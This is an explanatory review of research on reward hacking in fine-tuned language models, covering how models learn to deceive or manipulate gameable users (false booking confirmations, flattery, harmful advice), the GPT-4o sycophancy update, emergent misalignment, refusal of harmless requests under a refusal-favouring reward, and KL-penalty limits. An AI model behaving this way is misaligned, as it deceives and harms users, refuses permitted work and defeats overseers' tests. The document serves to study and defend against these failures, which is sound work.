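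This is arguably worse than the lie, because someone who decides to stay at home may never find out, while someone with a false confirmation finds out by the night of the show. In a talk on *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole. As long as the ratings reward manipulation, removing one form of it encourages another that the detector doesn't recognise.

Filtering can remove the conversations that teach the exploit, whereas adding general safety data leaves them in the training set. But filtering works only as well as the filter's definition of harm. A rising veto rate is also a warning, and when nearly every conversation in a round fails the check, the developer has good reason to stop the run.

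### Why larger models were safer in one task and worse in another

The mixing experiments do not show how far a model's earlier safety training can protect it. Eshuijs and colleagues provide some evidence from GRPO runs that included no safety data. They trained each of 11 chat models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, three times in adapted versions of therapy-talk, action-advice and political-questions.

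For each model, they measured how strongly its replies encouraged harmful behaviour or, in the political conversations, sided with the user. They then subtracted the average for other users from the average for gameable users and recorded the largest gap during training. The gap measures how much a model targets gameable users, so a model that gave equally bad advice to everybody would have a gap of zero.

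In therapy-talk, larger models tended to have smaller gaps, with a rank correlation between size and gap of −0.84 (on a scale from −1 to +1). In action-advice and political-questions, larger models tended to exploit gameable users more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72.

In both therapy-talk and action-advice, a user asks a chatbot about a harmful habit or temptation, so the contrast between them is puzzling. In therapy-talk, the chatbot is described as a therapist, and the notes list the user's vulnerabilities. In action-advice, it is described as a friendly, helpful chatbot and there are no notes, so a model can recognise gameable users only by how eagerly their messages seek approval.

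Eshuijs and colleagues changed action-advice one feature at a time to find out which of these differences mattered. Calling the chatbot a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between size and exploitation. Adding notes about vulnerable users moved the results slightly closer to those of therapy-talk, but the runs varied a lot. The correlations came close to the therapy-talk values only when they also removed the differences in writing style.

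They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings, such as a therapist's role or a note that the user is easily led, and are also better at noticing and exploiting an approval-seeking tone. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that the word "gullible" may make a model more careful, which would explain why their model learned more slowly from gullibility than from favourite colours.

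The reward may also have favoured harm less strongly in therapy-talk. In replies to gameable users, the harm score explained 65% of the variation in reward in political-questions, 29% in action-advice and only 5% in therapy-talk. Cautious replies got lower ratings in all three, but in therapy-talk a reply could score well without encouraging anything dangerous. Eshuijs and colleagues warn against reading too much into the 5%, because their models produced few very harmful replies in therapy-talk for the rater to reward.

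A safeguard can look effective in one environment because of a line in the system prompt. A developer who moves the model to a task with a different prompt may lose the protection, even if users ask about the same things.

### What on-policy training protected

Eshuijs and colleagues use the term *safety buffer* for the protection a model has when earlier safety training has made harmful replies too rare for on-policy training to reinforce. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning and off-policy reinforcement learning, which train a model on text from other sources, lack this buffer. That's plausible, since such text can contain harmful replies that the model would never have written. But they trained only with GRPO, so they did not compare it with these other methods. Training on the model's own replies is also not enough protection by itself, since the conversations in the KTO experiments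 came from the current model too, and it still learned the exploits.

Eshuijs and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of each model's buffer before training by comparing the probabilities it assigned to a set of harmful replies and a set of safe ones. Within a model family, the more capable models nearly always assigned relatively lower probabilities to the harmful replies, although across all 11 models the measure had almost no correlation with size (between 0.00 and 0.13). The pattern within families held even in action-advice and political-questions, where the more capable models exploited users more after training, so a model can assign very low probabilities to harmful replies in general and still learn the particular kind that a task rewards.

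### Which benchmarks predicted the harm

Developers often choose a starting model partly for its safety scores, so Eshuijs and colleagues checked whether those scores predicted exploitation. The table gives rank correlations between several measures and the exploitation gap. A higher safety score means a safer model, so a useful score should have a strongly negative correlation with the gap. With 11 models, a correlation must be above roughly 0.6 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

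| Measured before training | Therapy-talk | Action-advice | Political-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| General capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Low sycophancy | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Low discrimination | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| Ethical behaviour (Machiavelli benchmark) | +0.13 | −0.05 | −0.28 |

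Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its safety rules, had almost no relation to exploitation in any setting. Many people mean this resistance when they call a model safe, but it seems to be separate from the ability to resist a reward for pleasing a friendly user.

The sycophancy test was a good predictor in action-advice, where models exploited users by picking up on their wish for approval. In political-questions, the correlation was weaker and not significant, and leaving out a single model could erase it. One would expect the test to work at least as well there, since the exploit is agreeing with the user's politics. In therapy-talk, the correlation was slightly in the wrong direction.

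The discrimination test has significant correlations in two environments, but they have opposite signs, so the test is useless as a general guide. Its correlations follow the same pattern as those for model size, so the test may just be reflecting size. Seven safety scores and three environments give 21 correlations, and about one would look significant by chance even if none of the tests predicted anything.

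Eshuijs and colleagues found that most benchmark scores from before training didn't predict which models would learn to exploit users. Even after a model had learned to do so, the benchmarks that Williams and colleagues ran failed to show it. A sycophancy test is still worth running when the exploit depends on guessing what a user wants to hear, but a good result isn't enough to show that the model is safe.

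### Simulated users, small models and one kind of safety data

Real use differs from the simulations. Booking tools don't fail every time, and people who skip their transplant medication don't always have a good experience. The gameable therapy users also rewarded approval of their worst impulses more consistently than most real people would. Williams and colleagues concede much of this, but reply that the 2% result makes it less important. If even a few real users rate replies this way, and the model can recognise them, training can teach it to exploit their feedback.

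The user ratings also depended on which model gave them. When Eshuijs and colleagues had a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeat the scoring, only 12% of its user ratings fell within one point of the originals, compared with 82% of its harm scores. The harm measurements therefore look fairly reliable, and three human annotators agreed with the judge about as well as with one another. But a different simulated user would have rewarded somewhat different behaviour, which might have made the exploits easier or harder to learn.

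There is less evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues didn't train on feedback from real users, which would have been expensive and, for conversations about heroin, ethically hard to defend. They cite instead a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback taught language models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right.

Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour emerge in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they did not report how the effect of safety data changes with model size. The largest models in the GRPO experiments had 14 billion parameters. Leading models today are far more capable, and because the effect of size reversed between environments, we cannot safely extrapolate these results to them. More capable models might follow their safety training more faithfully or find subtler exploits, and quite possibly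 both.

The most important gap in the evidence on data mixing is that both safety datasets consist of preference pairs from general chat. Neither was written for a therapy bot with notes on its users or a booking assistant with a broken tool. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that adding general chat data won't cancel a gameable reward, but only weak evidence about whether safety data that closely resembles the task would.

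### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model had flattered real users, and it had also fuelled their anger and reinforced negative emotions.

User feedback is only one part of ChatGPT's training. According to OpenAI's description, reproduced in Willison (2025), an update starts with supervised fine-tuning on a broad set of ideal responses, followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said it added users' clicks to these signals because they are often useful, as a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it said the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been helping to keep sycophancy in check.

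Combining reward signals differs from mixing in safety data because the older signal scored the same answers that users were rating, so with enough weight it could directly outweigh their taste for flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on the older signal, the candid reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. A developer can therefore make a well-behaved reward gameable by adding a new signal, without removing any safeguard.

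Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, noted that this was the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Lowe considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI first gave a narrower explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

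The episode shows that a reward from real users can push a widely used model toward a milder form of the behaviour that the simulations produced, and that the developer's tests can miss it. It doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks, because OpenAI made several changes at once and published no comparison run without the new signal.

Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations. Users also liked it in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. But some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off". According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testers' instructions covered tone and style but did not explicitly mention sycophancy.

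The A/B tests relied on much the same kind of judgement as the new reward, so they were bound to look favourable if the model had learned to please people. Users who enjoy flattery will click thumbs-up during training and prefer the flattering version in a test. The testers' unease was the only warning that didn't depend on whether users were pleased, and OpenAI launched the update anyway.

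## Choosing the safety data: amount, source and likeness to the task

Williams and colleagues mixed in two public sets of chat preferences, which leaves open whether better-chosen data would have worked. Most experiments that compare kinds of safety data use supervised fine-tuning, with no reward to game, and measure whether a behaviour in the training examples spreads to other topics. So they are good evidence about the side effects of training but only indirect evidence about reward exploits.

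### How much data to add

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for safeguards that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. *Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. To produce it, they fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice.

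They compared five safeguards. One interleaved harmless instruction-following examples from WildGuardMix, a public dataset. Another added a KL penalty calculated on the task data, and a third penalised changes in the model's internal activations. The other two deliberately pushed the model toward bad behaviour during training so that the weights would change less in that direction. One of these added an "evil" direction to the model's activations, and the other used a system prompt telling it to be malicious.

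The table shows what interleaving did to the 7-billion-parameter model when the task was harmful medical advice. A second model judged the answers.

| Harmless examples added, as a share of the task data | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 11.2% | 51.7% |
| 1% | 12.7% | 12.4% | 51.6% |
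| 5% | 4.4% | 13.3% | 52.0% |
| 20% | 3.1% | 28.3% | 51.3% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 29.6% | 50.8% |

Adding about 270 harmless examples, or 5%, removed more than three quarters of the misaligned answers to general questions (second column). But the model kept giving harmful medical advice about half the time, however much harmless data the researchers added (last column). On the other three datasets, too, interleaving never changed the rate of bad behaviour within the task by more than about 3 percentage points.

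Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted a safeguard that would still let customers teach a model unusual behaviour. A developer with a gameable reward wants to keep the model from learning the exploit. The harmful medical advice corresponds to that exploit, and the general questions correspond to a safety benchmark. Interleaving improved the answers to the general questions without changing the medical advice, much as safety data improved benchmark results without changing the exploit when Williams and colleagues made it 75% of their training batches.

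The third column shows that with 20% added data, more than a quarter of the answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 11% with none. The 32-billion-parameter model stayed more coherent but needed more data. After medical training with 5% added data, it still gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions, and it took 50% to bring this down to about 1%. A developer can't safely assume that a share that worked on a smaller model will work on a larger one.

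Interleaving had little effect on how well the models learned harmless tasks. In one test, they had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, and interleaving did about as well. With the KL penalty on the task data, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty did not hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where models trained with it scored 45%, against 42% for ordinary fine-tuning.

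Kaczér and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement learning test, using GRPO on school maths problems. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without any safeguard, and to between 89% and 94% when they alternated GRPO batches with batches of harmless examples. The maths reward had no deliberate flaw, so the test doesn't show how interleaving would affect learning an exploit. But a safeguard that leaves a model free to learn whatever earns reward would preserve useful learning and also let the model learn to lie when lying earns reward.

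### Who wrote the answers

Azarbal and colleagues ran a similar experiment and had much less success with plain mixing. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, mixed in about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and tested it on general questions. The added examples slightly lowered the model's alignment score. Giving them more weight in training raised the score but made the model worse at the task.

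The amount of data can't explain the difference, since 270 examples had worked well for Kaczér and colleagues. Scoring may explain part of it. Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer that scored below 80 out of 100 for alignment as misaligned, while Kaczér and colleagues used a cutoff of 30, which would miss milder problems. The examples Azarbal and colleagues first used also seem to have been poor, since mixing worked better when they switched to a more diverse safety dataset.

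A commenter asked how harmless answers could make a model less aligned. Azarbal and colleagues replied that the answers had not come from the model they were training, so the model was probably just learning the patterns of that dataset. They also noted that the data consisted of preference pairs, and that some of the preferred answers were better than the alternative but not especially good. The same problem could arise whenever a developer turns preference pairs into good and bad examples, as Williams and colleagues did.

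Kaczér and colleagues tested more directly whether it matters who wrote the answers. They kept the prompts from WildGuardMix but had the original model write new answers before training began. With 50% added data, both sets of answers cut the smaller model's misaligned replies to general questions to well under 1% on all four datasets. However, 18% to 30% of its replies were incoherent with the public answers, compared with 11% to 15% with its own. The larger model benefited even more from its own answers. At 20% added data, they kept incoherence below 0.5% after training on code, legal or medical data, while the public answers left it at around 7%.

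So a model's own answers disturb its general behaviour less. They often prevented misalignment better than the public answers in the larger model, but not in the smaller one. For example, after legal training with 50% added data, 0.1% of the larger model's answers to general questions were misaligned when the added data was its own answers, compared with 0.7% when it was the public answers. With 5% added data, the two sources worked about equally well on the legal, medical and security data. These results partly support Azarbal and colleagues' explanation.

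#### Picking the most useful examples

A developer can also choose among existing answers. Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate example by how much harder its answer was to predict for misaligned models than for an aligned one:

s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε).

L_aligned is the aligned model's average loss per token on the answer, and L_mis is the same loss averaged over several deliberately misaligned models. The small constant ε stops very low losses from distorting the ranking. An answer scores high when it is likely under the aligned model but unlikely under the misaligned ones. The researchers didn't train any of the misaligned models on the dataset they were defending against, since a real provider wouldn't know in advance what a customer might upload.

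Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, because misaligned models seldom refuse. Training on these refusals made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers dropped any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start. Mixing in the remaining high-scoring examples at 5% reduced emergent misalignment in the smaller model by 94% on average, compared with about 87% for randomly chosen examples. In the larger model, the selected examples had no consistent advantage at 5%, but they did better on all four datasets at 50%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

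Selection did nothing about the task itself. The smaller model still gave misaligned answers to 52% of medical questions.

#### Where mixing does its job

Mixing in safety data works much better when forgetting is the only problem. *GR-SAP* tests it during supervised fine-tuning on five ordinary tasks, including school maths and medical exam questions. The model being trained writes its own safety prompts and answers them. A filter removes odd, repetitive or irrelevant prompts, a separate safety model flags unsafe answers, and the pipeline replaces those answers with corrected ones. The resulting prompts and answers make up 10% of the training data.

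The table shows the share of harmful responses on four sets of safety prompts, averaged over the five tasks. AEGIS and BeaverTails are publicly available safety datasets.

| Model | No safety data | AEGIS | BeaverTails | Self-written and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 31.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.4% | 11.8% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral | 45.5% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 13.7% |

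Adding BeaverTails made three of the four models far more harmful than adding no safety data, so choosing a dataset by its name is risky. The self-written data helped every model. For OLMo2, whose developers have published its original safety data, the self-written data did slightly better than the original (0.5% against 0.6%). Accuracy on the tasks mostly changed by less than a percentage point, but Mistral lost 9 points on a test of pronoun resolution and 4 on the medical questions.

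Correcting the answers mattered more than who wrote them, at least for Llama 3. Training on its own uncorrected answers reduced harmful responses only from 6.3% to 5.9%. Leaving out the unsafe answers brought the figure to 5.0%, and correcting them brought it to 0.6%. A model learns little from repeating answers it already gives, and repeating unsafe ones preserves them.

When the researchers raised the share of safety data from 10% to 30% in Llama 3's maths training, harmful responses to one set of adversarial prompts rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. They suggest that the extra data made the model drift. Alternatively, the corrected answers may have run out. The recipe uses equal numbers of corrected and ordinary answers only while there are enough corrected ones, so raising the share could have lowered the proportion of corrected answers, which are the most useful part of the data.

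None of these tasks rewarded harmful behaviour, so the safety data only had to prevent forgetting.

### How closely the prompts resemble the task

The safety data in these experiments was mostly general. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) compared general data with data aimed at a particular failure in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They trained four small open models on 1,000 examples of good advice about keeping or sharing information, such as preserving research data so others can reproduce a result. The models then applied the same advice where it didn't belong, for instance to mobile app users' personal data. The share of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 12–31%, depending on the model.

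Bakman and colleagues found that adding general safety data didn't reliably help, even with 4,000 examples, four times as many as in the task data. But adding only 50 good answers to privacy questions brought misalignment back to its level before training. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote those answers, so prompts that closely matched the task worked even though the model being trained hadn't written the answers to them.

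Bakman and colleagues traced the failure to how the models represent the questions internally. Before training, the models represented questions about research data and questions about app users very similarly, so an update that changed the response to one also changed the response to the other. They represented general chat prompts differently. This suggests that the prompts offered little protection because training on them does little to teach the model how the two similar kinds of question differ.

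Azarbal and colleagues saw the same pattern in their second experiment. They trained a small model, Gemma-2-2b-it, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at maths but also started confirming wrong answers, even to problems it solved correctly when asked directly. As safety data, the researchers used conversations in which the assistant corrected users who were wrong about capital cities, but the model stopped agreeing with wrong divisors only when the corrections were about divisors.

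They then built a toy version of the problem, in which the same model learned to name a colour from the position of a point and a trigger word. Retraining it to swap the colours when the trigger was a positive-emotion word ruined its answers for every other category of trigger. When the retraining data also included one trigger from another category, the model mostly learned only that trigger. With five triggers, answers for other categories usually recovered too. However, answers for negative-emotion words, the closest in meaning to the retrained ones, recovered slowly, and adding those words seldom improved answers for the other categories. The cases most similar to a changed behaviour may therefore need the most data.

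#### Matched data against a reward

The privacy experiment does not show that 50 well-chosen examples can remove an exploit. Nothing in its training data favoured misusing app users' data. The bad answers were a side effect, so the matched examples had no competing training signal to overcome, whereas a gameable reward would reinforce the exploit throughout the run.

With the invented rewards used earlier, more than two sevenths of the failed bookings had to come from the safety data. If a run contains 5,000 failed bookings rated by users, the developer therefore needs more than 2,000 matched ones in the safety data, or more than about 5,000 under GRPO. Someone who can score that many failed bookings correctly can probably correct the reward instead.

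Matched examples also protect only the contexts that the developer has thought of. Bakman and colleagues took theirs from the same collection as the test questions, which a developer who hasn't yet found the exploit won't be able to do. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that chat-style safety training removed reward-hacking models' misbehaviour on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tasks. Safety data should therefore include the tools, error messages and long interactions that the model will encounter in use, even if the developer can't predict which of them will matter.

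### Training on the data or using it as a constraint

A developer can use a set of safety prompts and answers to train the model to imitate the answers, or to measure how much the model has changed and penalise the change. Azarbal and colleagues compared seven methods, including both of these.

A KL penalty calculated on the alignment data worked best of the constraints. During training, the researchers ran the same 300 or so examples through the current model and the original, compared the probabilities each gave to the next token, and penalised the difference. In the medical experiment, this penalty and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, best balanced learning the task with staying aligned elsewhere. Plain mixing did worse with the same limited data.

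In the divisor experiment, the KL penalty again looked promising, as did a penalty on changes in the model's internal representations. *Gradient projection*, which removes from each task update the part that points along the gradient of the alignment data, gave the best single result. The results varied a lot across six training runs, so the ranking is uncertain. The two remaining methods, which restricted the directions the weights could move in, both did poorly.

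The commenter who had asked about the harmless answers was also surprised by how far apart the KL penalty and mixing were, because in one case they amount to the same thing. For a prompt x, the divergence of the model in training, π, from the reference model, π₀, can be written as

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = E[−log π(y | x)] − H(π₀),

where the average is over answers y that the reference model writes, and H(π₀) is the entropy of those answers, a measure of how varied they are. H(π₀) doesn't depend on π, so training can't change it. The other term is the ordinary loss from imitating the reference model's answers. Training on enough self-written answers therefore has the same effect as a KL penalty of this form. (The penalty in the earlier formula has the two models the other way round, and averages over answers from the model in training.)

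When somebody else wrote the answers, imitating them pulls the model toward that writer's style and mistakes. The KL penalty only compares the trained model with the original on that text, so a clumsy answer does less damage. This fits Azarbal and colleagues' explanation and the experiment by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, in which imitating supplied answers made a model refuse far more often, but matching the original model's scores did not.

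However, if the reference model answers a prompt unsafely, the penalty preserves that answer. Llama 3 needed corrected answers to become safer than it had been, and a constraint alone could not have supplied them.

Neither method changes which answer gets the highest reward on a booking prompt. Azarbal and colleagues wanted a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved well everywhere else, and the KL penalty on alignment data was among the best ways to produce it. If the bad advice were an exploit, such a model would pass general safety tests and cheat at its task. To restrain the exploit directly, the penalty has to apply to the task prompts, where it can also hold back honest learning, as the swapped arithmetic showed.

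### When the safety objective is gameable too

In reinforcement learning, safety prompts often have their own reward. The worked example of mixed training gave 1 point for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one. Under that rule, a model that refuses every request gets the maximum reward, because refusals count as harmless.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in models that read images as well as text. They trained Qwen3-VL models on pictures paired with questions. The models were supposed to answer the harmless questions and refuse the risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then judged how often the trained models gamed the reward.

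| Model size (parameters) | Reward that favours refusal | Reward that also checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

The main exploit under the first reward was refusing harmless requests. These refusals became more common when the questions were near the border between safe and risky, rising to 48.1% for the smallest model. Larger models gamed the reward less, but size didn't make up for a bad reward. After training on the first reward, 55% of the largest model's responses were worse than before reinforcement learning, compared with 26% after training with the answer check.

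Yao and colleagues designed the first reward to invite refusals, so these rates don't measure how often real safety rewards fail. They do show how easily a safety score can rise while the model becomes less useful. Adding checks can also make gaming worse. When the researchers gave extra reward for mentioning what was in the picture, verified by keywords, gaming increased by 2 to 3 percentage points at every model size. A model could name a few objects without using the picture to answer the question.

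With a safety reward of this kind, the booking assistant could learn a second exploit, turning away awkward but harmless customers, while still lying to the others about their tickets.

### A short decision guide

1. Run the fine-tuning once without safety data, and measure behaviour on the task separately from general safety. If only general safety gets worse, mixing is a sensible remedy. If the model learns an exploit, work on the reward before collecting more chat data.
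2. Start with a share of 5% to 10%, then try a smaller and a larger one. Count incoherent answers and refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful answers.
3. Have the original model write the answers, and correct the unsafe ones instead of deleting them. Read a sample of any public dataset before using it.
4. Include prompts with the same tools, instructions and errors as the task, and keep some of them out of training for later tests.
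5. Use a KL penalty on the safety prompts if the original model already answers them well. If it doesn't, train on corrected answers.
6. If the safety prompts carry a reward, include harmless requests for which a refusal scores badly.

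## Setting the KL penalty: how much it restrains and what it costs

Unlike general safety data, a KL penalty calculated on the task prompts acts directly on the lie about a failed booking. Whether the lie still brings a net gain after the penalty depends on the size of its reward, how rare it was before fine-tuning, and the penalty's weight, β.

### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

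Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sums run over all possible answers y and the probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard solution. A Lagrange multiplier c takes care of the constraint, and setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + c = 0.

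Rearranging, log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials gives the formula used earlier for the best policy, which amounts to a simple recipe: multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the total is 1. For any two answers a and b, the rescaling cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

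Suppose the reference model falsely confirms 0.1% of the time and reports honestly otherwise, and a false confirmation earns 1 more unit of reward than an honest report.

| β | Factor by which the lie's odds grow | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |

Halving β squares the factor, which is why the outcome changes so sharply between 0.2 and 0.1. At a β of about 0.145, half of the replies are lies. Holding lies to 1% of replies requires a β of about 0.43. If the lie had started at one in a million replies, 0.11 would be enough to meet the same limit. No value of β brings the lie below its starting rate, so the penalty can limit how much an exploit grows but can't remove one that the model already uses.

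Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the true reward a model loses by optimising a flawed proxy depends on the same exponential, exp(error/β), where the error is the gap between the two rewards for a given answer. A small β is therefore most dangerous when the proxy is badly wrong about a few answers.

### When honest work and cheating earn the same

In many coding tasks, the exploit and an honest solution earn the same reward because both pass the test. The reward difference is then zero, so the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value for any β. Training makes only the solutions that fail the test less likely.

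The next table gives invented starting rates for an easy and a hard problem. A pass earns 1, whether honest or not, and a failure earns 0.

| | Honest pass | Exploit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, before training | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| Easy problem, β = 0.5 | 44.9% | 0.4% | 54.6% |
| Easy problem, β = 0.1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| Hard problem, before training | 0.01% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
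| Hard problem, β = 0.5 | 0.07% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Hard problem, β = 0.1 | 8.7% | 87.3% | 4.0% |

On the easy problem, a weak penalty works better because the model learns to solve the problem almost every time, and the exploit stays a hundred times rarer than honest solutions. On the hard problem, the exploit starts out ten times more common than honest solutions, so with the same weak penalty the model ends up mostly using the exploit. A strong penalty prevents this, but the model then learns almost nothing.

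A single β for the whole run has to suit both problems. The developer may do better to drop the prompts that the reference model almost never solves honestly, since training favors the exploit on those, and then use a weaker penalty on the rest.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) study this behaviour of the formula as a cause of lost variety. They show that with a weak penalty, or with equal rewards for every correct answer, the optimum tends to concentrate on a few answers. Their remedy spreads probability evenly over all the high-reward answers. This is useful when all those answers are good, but under a gameable reward it would presumably make a rare exploit as likely as common honest solutions.

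#### Estimating the outcome before training

A developer can apply the formula without training a model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues sample answers from the reference model, score them, and weight each by exp(r/β). The weighted average of the scores estimates the best policy's reward at that β, and the same samples give its KL divergence. On a safety task and a summarisation task, the reward estimates typically stabilised within about a thousand samples per prompt, though more slowly at small β.

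The same weights can be used to estimate the exploit's expected share of the answers, if somebody can identify the exploits in the sample. The estimate is unreliable when the exploit is rare. An exploit with a starting probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in a thousand samples, and the estimate would then be zero at every β.

The formula's estimate of the exploit rate is also a limit, which a real run may not reach simply because it stops short of the optimum. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained models with GRPO and two other common methods, all three methods produced rewards well below the best possible for a given divergence.

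### Rewards with extreme errors

The recipe works only if exp(r/β) has a finite average over the reference model's answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines rewards for which this average is infinite. The authors write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the scoring error, and they ask how often extreme scores occur.

A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. Financial returns are a common example. A quantity is *light-tailed* if that probability falls at least exponentially fast, as it does in a normal distribution.

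Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed over the reference model's answers, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. For example, suppose the probability that a reward exceeds t is 1/t³. The reference model then earns a reward above one million about once in 10¹⁸ answers. A new policy that does so five times in a million answers gains at least 5 units of average reward, yet its KL divergence is only about 0.00014. It otherwise behaves like the reference model, so its true value barely changes.

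They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Raising β doesn't help, because for any β, some policy of this kind gets more reward than the penalty subtracts.

The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think a real run would more likely drift far from the reference model while its reward climbed. More reassuringly, they also prove that if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value of the optimum grows without limit as β falls towards zero.

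The independence assumption is the weak point, and they acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate it. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only for answers of middling quality. Even without heavy tails, selecting for very high scores then mostly selects middling answers whose errors happened to raise their scores.

To find out which case applies in practice, they scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models. Most of the results looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. If the highest-scoring text they found had made up 1% of replies, the average reward would have risen by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of more than 13.

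A user's rating from 1 to 10 and a pass mark on a test both have a maximum, so neither can produce the catastrophe in its strict form. Bounded rewards can still be exploited in ordinary ways, as the lie in the first table shows. A developer whose reward has no maximum should look for extreme scores and consider capping them before tuning β. But the cap can cause problems if the extremes are real. Capping a trading system's rewards, for instance, would remove its incentive to avoid enormous losses.

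The proof also implies that a small KL divergence doesn't rule out reward hacking. Some developers adjust β during the run to keep the divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues argue that a model trained under such a limit may keep hacking and give up quality in its other answers instead, because it loses less reward that way.

### Sweeping β under a stronger judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found early evidence that a KL penalty might not help in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of human judgement and trained models against a proxy for it. At a given distance from the starting point, the penalty let a model reach a higher proxy score but did not measurably improve its gold-standard score. A developer in their position could have left out the penalty and stopped training at the same distance.

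In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with current models. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which graded answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its grades, then used these judges as the reward for training other models with GRPO. The judges that graded without reasoning first were easy to game. Models trained on them mostly reached the top grade from their own judge while their grade from gpt-oss-120b fell.

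To see whether a KL penalty would prevent this, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B against the largest of these judges, which has 14 billion parameters, with β at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. As judged by gpt-oss-120b, reward hacking looked similar at every setting.

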